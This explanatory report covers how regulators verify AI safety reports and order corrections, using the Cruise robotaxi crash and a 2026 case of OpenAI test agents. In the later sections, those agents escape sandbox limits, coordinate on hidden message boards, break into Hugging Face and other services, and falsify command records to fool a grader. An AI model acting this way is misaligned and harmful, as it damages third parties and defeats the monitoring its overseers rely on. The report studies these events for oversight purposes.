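# How government AI safety bodies check company safety reports and order corrections

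## What a company safety report says and what checking it takes

A safety report is a company's own account of how dangerous its artificial intelligence (AI) models are, how it tested them and what it did to limit the danger. The company may publish the report or file it with a regulator. The most important reports come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power they use in training, and sometimes also by revenue. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the industry's risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. A government that relies on a safety report needs to be able to check its accuracy and make the company act on the findings.

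A safety framework is a standing document in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it watches for and sets out what it will do when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A system card usually accompanies a model's release and describes the model's behaviour, test results and risks. In a risk report, the company argues from evidence that the overall risk is at a certain level. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried out this kind of report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the models' own misdirected actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. The company's framework now calls for a risk report every three to six months, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic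 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An incident report notifies an authority that a model caused harm, nearly did so or escaped its developer's control.

In each case the company decides what goes into the report. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed risk reports as a gain in transparency but added that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

### Four kinds of statement

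Most of what companies write in these documents falls under one of four headings, and each calls for different evidence.

| Kind of statement | What a company might write | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model can do | The model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own. | Tests that the checker designs and runs, on a version without safeguards |
| Safeguards: how well the protections work | Our filters stop nearly all requests for help with weapons. | Attempts to break the protections in the form customers receive; the filters' settings and error rates |
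| Conduct: what the company did | The safety team approved the model before release. | Decision records, training and testing logs, interviews with staff |
| Incidents: what went wrong | We know of no serious incident since our last report. | Internal incident logs, and accounts from employees, customers and victims |

Testers have the most practice checking statements about a model's capabilities, but even for these, a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. If a tester gets a model to write working attack code, the model can do it. A failed attempt could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the tester didn't find the right prompts and tools. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

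A statement about safeguards holds only for a particular configuration of the product. The same model can behave differently with a looser filter, a new tool or other standing instructions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating a test of one configuration as a test of the one the company actually runs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a company publishes only capability results measured with the safeguards on, the model looks less dangerous than it may prove once somebody finds a way around them.

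Testing a model cannot settle most conduct statements. A chatbot's answers won't show who approved its release or whether the company is running a riskier version internally. Brundage and colleagues note that developers keep many models, including research versions, variants for single customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable finding about the best-known model can therefore be true and still mislead. Some conduct statements are admissions. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses episodes from Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report, including one in which AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. An outsider would probably not have learned of that by testing Claude.

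A company's claim that no incidents occurred is difficult to check. The checker needs sources that the company does not control, which is one reason *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after release. Such sources can also supply early warning signs, meaning evidence of rising risk that appears before serious harm, such as a near miss, a capability threshold that a model has crossed, or an employee's disclosure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) looked at public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

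### From report to repair

For a safety report to lead to a safer product, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Report: the company describes the risk or the incident fully enough for somebody else to examine it.
2. Check: someone independent of the company tests what it wrote.
3. Finding: the checker reaches a conclusion definite enough to act on, and an authority receives it.
4. Order: the authority issues a corrective order, a legally binding instruction to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall the product. Where delay would be dangerous it may first impose an interim measure, a temporary order that takes effect before the investigation is complete.
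5. Proof that the fix worked: someone tests the product again, in the form that people now use.

A hypothetical company has a model that can help people attack the control software of power stations. A filter blocks such requests in the public chatbot, but the company has switched it off for certain business customers. Oversight can fail at several points, and each failure leaves some customers with the unfiltered model. If the company leaves the exemption out of its safety report, nobody knows to look for it. If the company reports it but the checker can test only the public chatbot, the checker will see a working filter and find no problem. A checker who can test the business version may discover the gap but have no agreed standard for calling it a failure, so the authority receives observations but no finding. If the authority has a clear finding but only the power to advise, it can send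 a letter, which the company may ignore. Finally, an authority that can order the company to restore the filter may accept its word that it has done so, and never learn that the next update switched the filter off again.

The last link is weaker for AI than for most products because the product keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that a finding list the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions no longer apply. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automatic monitoring would cover the parts that change fastest, such as how the model responds to users.

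### What a checker can see

The words evaluation, verification and audit describe different jobs, though people often use them interchangeably. An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do. Verification means checking a company's statement against evidence that the company did not select. An audit is an independent examination of whether a company follows stated rules, and it draws on the company's records, staff and systems as well as its models. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 12% of a set of hacking problems. A tester who gives the model other hacking problems is evaluating it. One who reruns the company's test, and goes through the logs for runs that the company left out, is verifying the figure. An auditor might ask whether the company's own framework required extra protection at 10%, and whether anyone put it in place. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation"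 more broadly, to cover organisations as well.)

How much of this a checker can do depends on its access. At the lowest level, the checker has only the public product and whatever the company publishes. It can test how the safeguards perform for an ordinary user, but it can't measure capability well, because the safeguards hide what the model could otherwise do and limits on the number of requests can leave too few answers for reliable statistics. The checker also can't start until after release, when any harm may already have begun.

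A second level of access is an interface to the model with its safeguards removed. The company may switch off the filters on requests and answers, supply a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse, and let the tester read the model's written reasoning. The tester can then estimate the worst the model could do if every safeguard failed, and can better tell whether it is refusing a task or unable to do it. This is still black-box access, meaning that the tester sends in text and reads what comes out. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

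Deeper access extends to the model's internal calculations and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Charnock and colleagues distinguish partial (grey-box) access from full (white-box) access. With partial access, a tester may see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. The tester can use those probabilities to estimate how often the model picks a dangerous answer, whereas a black-box tester has to ask repeatedly and count. The tester may also train the model further on chosen examples, which can draw out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. Full access adds the model's complete internal activity, which the tester can alter or search for patterns associated with lying. Companies object on security grounds, since a tester with this much information might reconstruct parts of the model or leak a way past its safeguards. However, testers can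 do much of the work through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

To learn whether a developer followed its own release rules, a checker needs company records and access to staff. Even a complete set of the model's weights would not show this. The checker needs minutes of decisions, incident files, accounts of how the company used its computing power, and conversations with employees in several departments. With these, an auditor can discover that a company published only its favourable test results, or that its practice departs from its policy. Companies sometimes offer much less. Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Some early attempts are broader. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026),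 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that they use internally.

Outside testers need time about as much as they need access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of two Claude models in 2025 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones, and mostly find what is obvious.

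Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into four levels of assurance:

- Limited assurance takes weeks to a few months, at a cost of perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and relies on an interface to the model and some company documents. It can expose dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, but the auditor takes most company statements on trust.
- Moderate assurance takes months and $1 million or more. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads its decision records and interviews staff, and can detect negligence and selective reporting. A determined effort to conceal would probably succeed.
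- High assurance means years of continuous access to models, records and people. It would catch most concealment.
- Very high assurance is meant to hold up even against a company that is actively trying to cheat, and would include unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware itself.

In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the limited level and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates. Still, if the ranking is roughly right, no government, whatever its legal powers, could then have obtained an audit able to rule out deliberate deception by a frontier developer.

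### The first AI safety institutes

Governments began building their own capacity to test advanced models in 2023. Britain announced a taskforce that April and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The United States announced an institute the same month, inside its standards agency, and Japan followed in February 2024. None of the three had regulatory powers, according to Araujo, Fort and Guest's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions, though its tests might serve as an early warning. The government reasoned that most testing of leading models took place inside the companies, that outsiders could not verify the results, and that ministers had to understand the technology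 before they could regulate it well. Araujo and colleagues also see practical advantages in the lack of regulatory powers, since the institutes could stay small, technical and quick, and avoid much of the procedure and politics that come with authority over a large industry. Being part of government probably still helped them get access to models, because companies that refused risked stricter rules later.

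In 2025 the British and American bodies both dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the work itself would not change. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Under the plans of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, it would make voluntary agreements with developers, test for risks to national security and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments (US Department of Commerce, 2025). Neither announcement included a power to demand access to a model or to order a company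 to correct one.

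## The Cruise robotaxi crash: an incomplete report and the orders that followed

Companies that operate driverless cars in the United States have had to report certain crashes to the federal government since 2021. Cruise, a robotaxi company, left the worst part of an accident out of one of these reports. Public records cover every stage of the case, from the company's report to the repair it promised.

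On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath, reached 7 miles an hour and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV issues the state's permits for driverless cars. Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and so tried to pull the car out of traffic.

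### What the rules required and what Cruise filed

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, issued a standing general order in June 2021 that required companies to report specified crashes. It used an existing power to demand information from manufacturers, so Congress did not have to pass a new law. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, a later settlement, sets out the rules as they stood in 2023. A company had to report a crash within one calendar day of learning about it and send an update on the tenth day. If it received important new information after that, it had to send another update by the middle of the following month. Companies had to provide "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form, and each day of non-compliance counted as a separate violation.

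Much of what the public knows about events inside Cruise comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired three weeks after the crash. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) made the resulting report public. It gives this timeline for 3 October, the day after the crash:

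- 3:45 a.m.: An engineering director posts in the company's emergency chat that the car moved again after the collision. He tells a colleague he believes the pedestrian was underneath.
- 6:28 a.m.: Staff receive a link to the full recording, 45 seconds of footage from nine cameras, which shows the dragging.
- Morning: Cruise briefs NHTSA by video call. The recording cuts out before the car moves again, and nobody from Cruise mentions the dragging.
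- 10:59 a.m.: NHTSA asks for the recording.
- 1:40 p.m.: Cruise sends it.
- 2:37 p.m.: Cruise files its one-day report, with no mention of the dragging.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the day's meetings with officials. The paralegal who drafted the one-day report said he was not among them, but a senior company lawyer who had to approve the draft had discussed the dragging that morning. For the ten-day report, the same paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the pedestrian. One answered no, meaning only that he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal also checked the incident database, then reported to NHTSA that nothing had changed. (Quinn Emanuel dates this report to 10 October and NHTSA to 11 October.) Cruise first described the dragging in a report of 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

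Quinn Emanuel found several reasons for the omission. Executives were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. The staff who briefed officials assumed that officials would understand the recording without explanation and would ask about anything that concerned them. Some employees also believed that the written report had to cover only the collision and not what the car did afterwards, but the firm found this hard to reconcile with the wording of the form.

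### How the omission came to light

On 13 October an NHTSA official told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging only by watching the recording, according to Cruise employees whom Quinn Emanuel interviewed. Cruise supplied the recording, but the car's cameras had captured the whole event automatically, so NHTSA could compare the written report with evidence that nobody at Cruise had composed. Cruise staff had also made several edited clips, which would have been much less useful to NHTSA. Journalists saw one that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

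California's DMV took longer to get the full recording. Its officials remembered that the video shown at their 3 October meeting ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present said they had played the full version, and a forensic examination of the presenter's computer did not establish which account was right. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full recording over a poor internet connection. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging, and the DMV learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. It then asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras. On 13 October Cruise presented footage from only six, leaving out the low front views that showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. The officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second original the same day.

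San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials had seen the full recording over a working connection on the afternoon of 3 October. They spotted the problem without prompting from Cruise and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Cruise confirmed that it was.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, citing four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, including the October crash. The other two had appeared only in social media posts by the public.

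### Stopping the cars

The DMV acted first. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full recording, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. Its two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information to the DMV.

The suspension took effect immediately. Cruise could request a hearing within five days, but a request would not lift the suspension. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), a suspension has no set length, and Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the faults. The DMV asked for an analysis of the cause, evidence that Cruise had tested its changes, and an explanation of why it had not shared complete and unedited data at the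 start. The DMV could therefore act without first establishing exactly what was wrong with the software.

The order applied only in California. On 27 October Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere, and on 2 November it filed a recall of 950 automated driving systems. American law requires manufacturers to recall products with safety defects, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company does not start one. Cruise's recall was formally voluntary, though it came after NHTSA had opened its investigation. Cruise promised to update the software before any car drove without a human again. It said the new software would have kept the car still after the October collision.

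### Penalties and follow-up

The fines took much longer. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises paid passenger services, had approved an expansion of Cruise's driverless service in August 2023 in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). A Cruise employee phoned the commission the day after the crash and did not mention the dragging. The commission requested information on 5 October and received the full recording on 19 October. Cruise later offered to settle for $75,000. In a January 2024 ruling, the CPUC asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the commission had lacked the full details. Claims Journal (2024) reported that June that Cruise had agreed to pay that amount, the maximum penalty, and to supply the commission with collision reports.

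NHTSA's consent order followed on 26 September 2024. A consent order is a settlement that binds the company and that the agency can enforce in court. Cruise had to pay $1.5 million and submit a plan to improve its crash reporting within 60 days. It also had to report to NHTSA every 90 days on four subjects:

- the number of vehicles it operated and the miles they drove, by postal code
- material updates to the driving software
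- known traffic violations
- the safety measures it used to decide whether to expand or shrink its operations

NHTSA and Cruise were also to meet every 90 days. The order would last two years and could be extended for a third. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. The order's terms gave NHTSA far more to examine than a description of a single crash, but they did not provide for an outside auditor, so the agency still relied heavily on what Cruise chose to report.

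In November 2024 Cruise settled a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record. It paid $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which means prosecutors will not pursue the charge as long as the company keeps to the terms. Cruise also had to run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

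To avoid a trial, Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge, which included an intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and General Motors, had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The firm had not interviewed any regulators. This difference is a reason for caution about investigations that companies commission into their own conduct, even those with unlimited access to staff and records, though neither document establishes what individual employees intended.

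The three payments total about $2.1 million. Cruise agreed to them between eight and thirteen months after the crash, long after its driverless cars had come off the road. The fines may have discouraged other companies from filing incomplete reports, but the permit suspension and the recall dealt with the immediate danger.

### Since the Cruise case

In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business and later absorbed what was left of the company. Cruise had not resumed driverless passenger service by then, so it never ran its repaired cars in ordinary traffic without a human ready to take over.

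NHTSA relaxed the reporting rules the following year. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. The agency dropped the compulsory ten-day update, but companies must still send important new information by the following month. Companies that fail to report fully or truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

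NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the agency lengthened the deadline because one-day reporting forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. They add that most companies contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Cruise had done so within hours but had still left out the dragging. A longer deadline might have given its paralegal time to talk to the engineers, but an early phone call does not replace a complete account. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2025) complained that the amended order did not meaningfully address underreporting.

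More recent cases at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a Waymo car failed to stop properly for a school bus. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said that its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo had announced its fix, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's reports let NHTSA check the repair without relying on Waymo's own figures.

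In June 2026 Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Seven had done so in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. Waymo first restricted freeway driving, then installed new software on all its driverless cars by 29 June (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). That November, California barred its cars from freeways, and days later Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, some of which had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The earlier update had not been enough to keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes, though the new freeway incidents may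 have had a different cause from those in the spring.

### Where the comparison with general-purpose models fails

A serious car crash is hard to hide. In San Francisco, firefighters had to free the woman from beneath the Cruise car, and police and bystanders were also there. Crashes are also fairly easy to count, and NHTSA publishes running totals for automated vehicles, though it warns that some crashes may appear twice. Harm done by a general-purpose model can leave no comparable public evidence. If somebody uses a chatbot to help plan a cyberattack, the victim may never learn that a model was involved, and the conversation may exist only in the developer's logs. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one incident before they could compare companies or follow a trend.

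Cruise also needed California's permission to operate, which the state could withdraw quickly, leaving the company to show that it deserved to get it back. In most countries, a developer can release a general-purpose model without a permit, so a government that wants to stop it needs some other legal power. The order may also be harder to carry out. Waymo owned every car in its June recall and could keep them off freeways while it changed the software. A developer can similarly restrict a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

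## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach: a warning sign outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human directed the attack. OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software, and had removed some of the safeguards included in the versions its customers use. Unlike the Cruise crash, the attack had no bystanders. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but could not tell whose model was behind it. California already required developers to report serious AI incidents, but a state official said that this one did not meet the law's threshold.

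### The breach and its discovery

The first signs appeared two months before the attack. This timeline draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

- 12 May: During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation.
- Late May: An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages in this way, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission.
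- 26 June: Agents gain administrator rights over the shared service.
- 4–5 July: Heavy agent activity knocks out the service. OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the service and resumes testing. The leaders handling the incident do not realise that agents have been communicating.
- 8 July: Agents have set up a new message board and regained internet access.
- 10–12 July: Agents find exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, break into its servers and spread through its systems.
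- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it had detected earlier that week and reported to law enforcement.
- 19 July: A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI publicly discloses its part.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside research organisations publish their own.

OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI later acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the breach. It had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests.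 OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI also took weeks to disclose the details. In its first statement, which it called preliminary, OpenAI (2026) said a "pre-release model" had looked for the test's answers. A week later, it added that the model was a research prototype never intended for release and that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services. On 5 August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that agents had been using improvised message boards since May.

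### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

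OpenAI chose the period under investigation, which lasted 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the sightings in May and the agents' further intrusions into OpenAI's own network after 13 July. Nearly all the records that the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered:

- the models involved
- the instructions the agents had received
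- the sequence of events
- the agents' reasoning
- any attempts at concealment
- collaboration between agents
- whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct (a question OpenAI requested)

The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise extended, or how well the company had investigated it and planned repairs. They did not look into how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could therefore check statements about the agents, but few about OpenAI's conduct. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question. OpenAI has admitted that a team saw warning signs in May, but the investigators did not check that account or see the company's report before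 publication.

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but stayed for six. They started with about 285 transcripts (records of what individual agents did and wrote) that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This tested OpenAI's selection, but it could not reveal messages missing from the company's copy of the board.

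They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the prototype that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had locked it away after the breach.

METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI computing credits. Many transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data at one point, and it described one agent's malicious submission to Hugging Face without making clear that the act was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) pointed out that one company had supplied the funding, the tool and the subject of the inquiry. It also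 quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who criticized the "completely inadequate human time".

The investigators also depended on OpenAI because GPT-5.6 Sol's safety filters got in the way of their work on the attack data until the company switched them off. Hugging Face had run into the same problem with commercial models during its own investigation, so it used a Chinese model that it could download and run on its own computers. A government investigating a similar attack would need either the developer's cooperation or a capable model of its own.

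OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement. It limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. They also said that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

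Despite these limits, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task. OpenAI also found some agents that refused to take part.

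The investigators also corrected part of OpenAI's first explanation. The agents seemed to be trying less to steal answers than to learn how the grading program worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents had found a way to produce the right answer by cheating, but assumed that the grader would check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

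The team found falsified records of the commands an agent had run in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples were small trials, although the team may have missed more sophisticated falsification. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, their aim was to fool the automated grader, not a human. That distinction matters for whether the law required OpenAI to report the breach.

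### Was the breach a "critical safety incident"?

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026, while the main duties in Illinois begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The definition has four categories, which appear in both the California law (AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the Illinois law (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

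| Category | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury" | No known injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed dangers, but the damage was far below the required scale: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
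| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI arguably lost control, but there was no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

Only the fourth category could apply without physical injury or enormous financial loss, and an incident must meet all of that category's conditions.

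The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions but public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide it. The falsified records revealed in August strengthen the case that the agents met this condition. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a grading program, which is not obviously a control or monitoring. However, its staff would also read those records to find out what an agent had done.

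The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The broadcaster KQED, in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, took this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill on assigned targets, not to draw out deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion depends on the purpose of the test.

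Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm, far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. They argue that greater hacking ability cannot be enough by itself, because most improvements in AI models increase the potential consequences of their actions. But OpenAI has called the breach a "warning shot" and written that its models are reaching a level of capability that could allow for real loss of control. The law gives no measure of a material increase, so a developer could reasonably conclude either that the breach met the condition or that it did not.

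California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not say which threshold he meant. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, listed several in response, including computing power and the billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, told the same hearing that he could not yet legally classify the incident.

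The hearing was 16 days before the findings about falsified records came out. The California State Assembly's background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised the reporting duty as covering death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and did not mention deception. Snow's statement is therefore good evidence of how the state treated the breach at the time, but it does not settle how the fourth category applies to the facts that emerged later. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation, and federal and European authorities have also made inquiries.

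The state might not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report its date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already contained more than that. Bauer-Kahan said the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under the law.

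### Other agent incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its test logs. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that an outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models were told it was offline. The organisations had names similar to those of the fictional targets. Anthropic notified them and published its findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

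Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Guru said one of the models in the first three cases was not a frontier model. California's law encourages developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models but does not require them to.

In late July, OpenAI wrote that a review of its records had found a small number of other cases in which models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. It said it was notifying the services' owners. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

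At least one incident affected a government. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

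The press reported another incident that OpenAI had not previously disclosed. Mission Local noted a Reuters report that linked the company to the hijacking of a German website by autonomous agents in May.

These cases became known through a victim's security team, journalists and companies searching their own logs. Snow told the hearing that all the incidents he had been following at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had become public through voluntary disclosure. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to how many have occurred, because a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

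### Reporting before harm occurs

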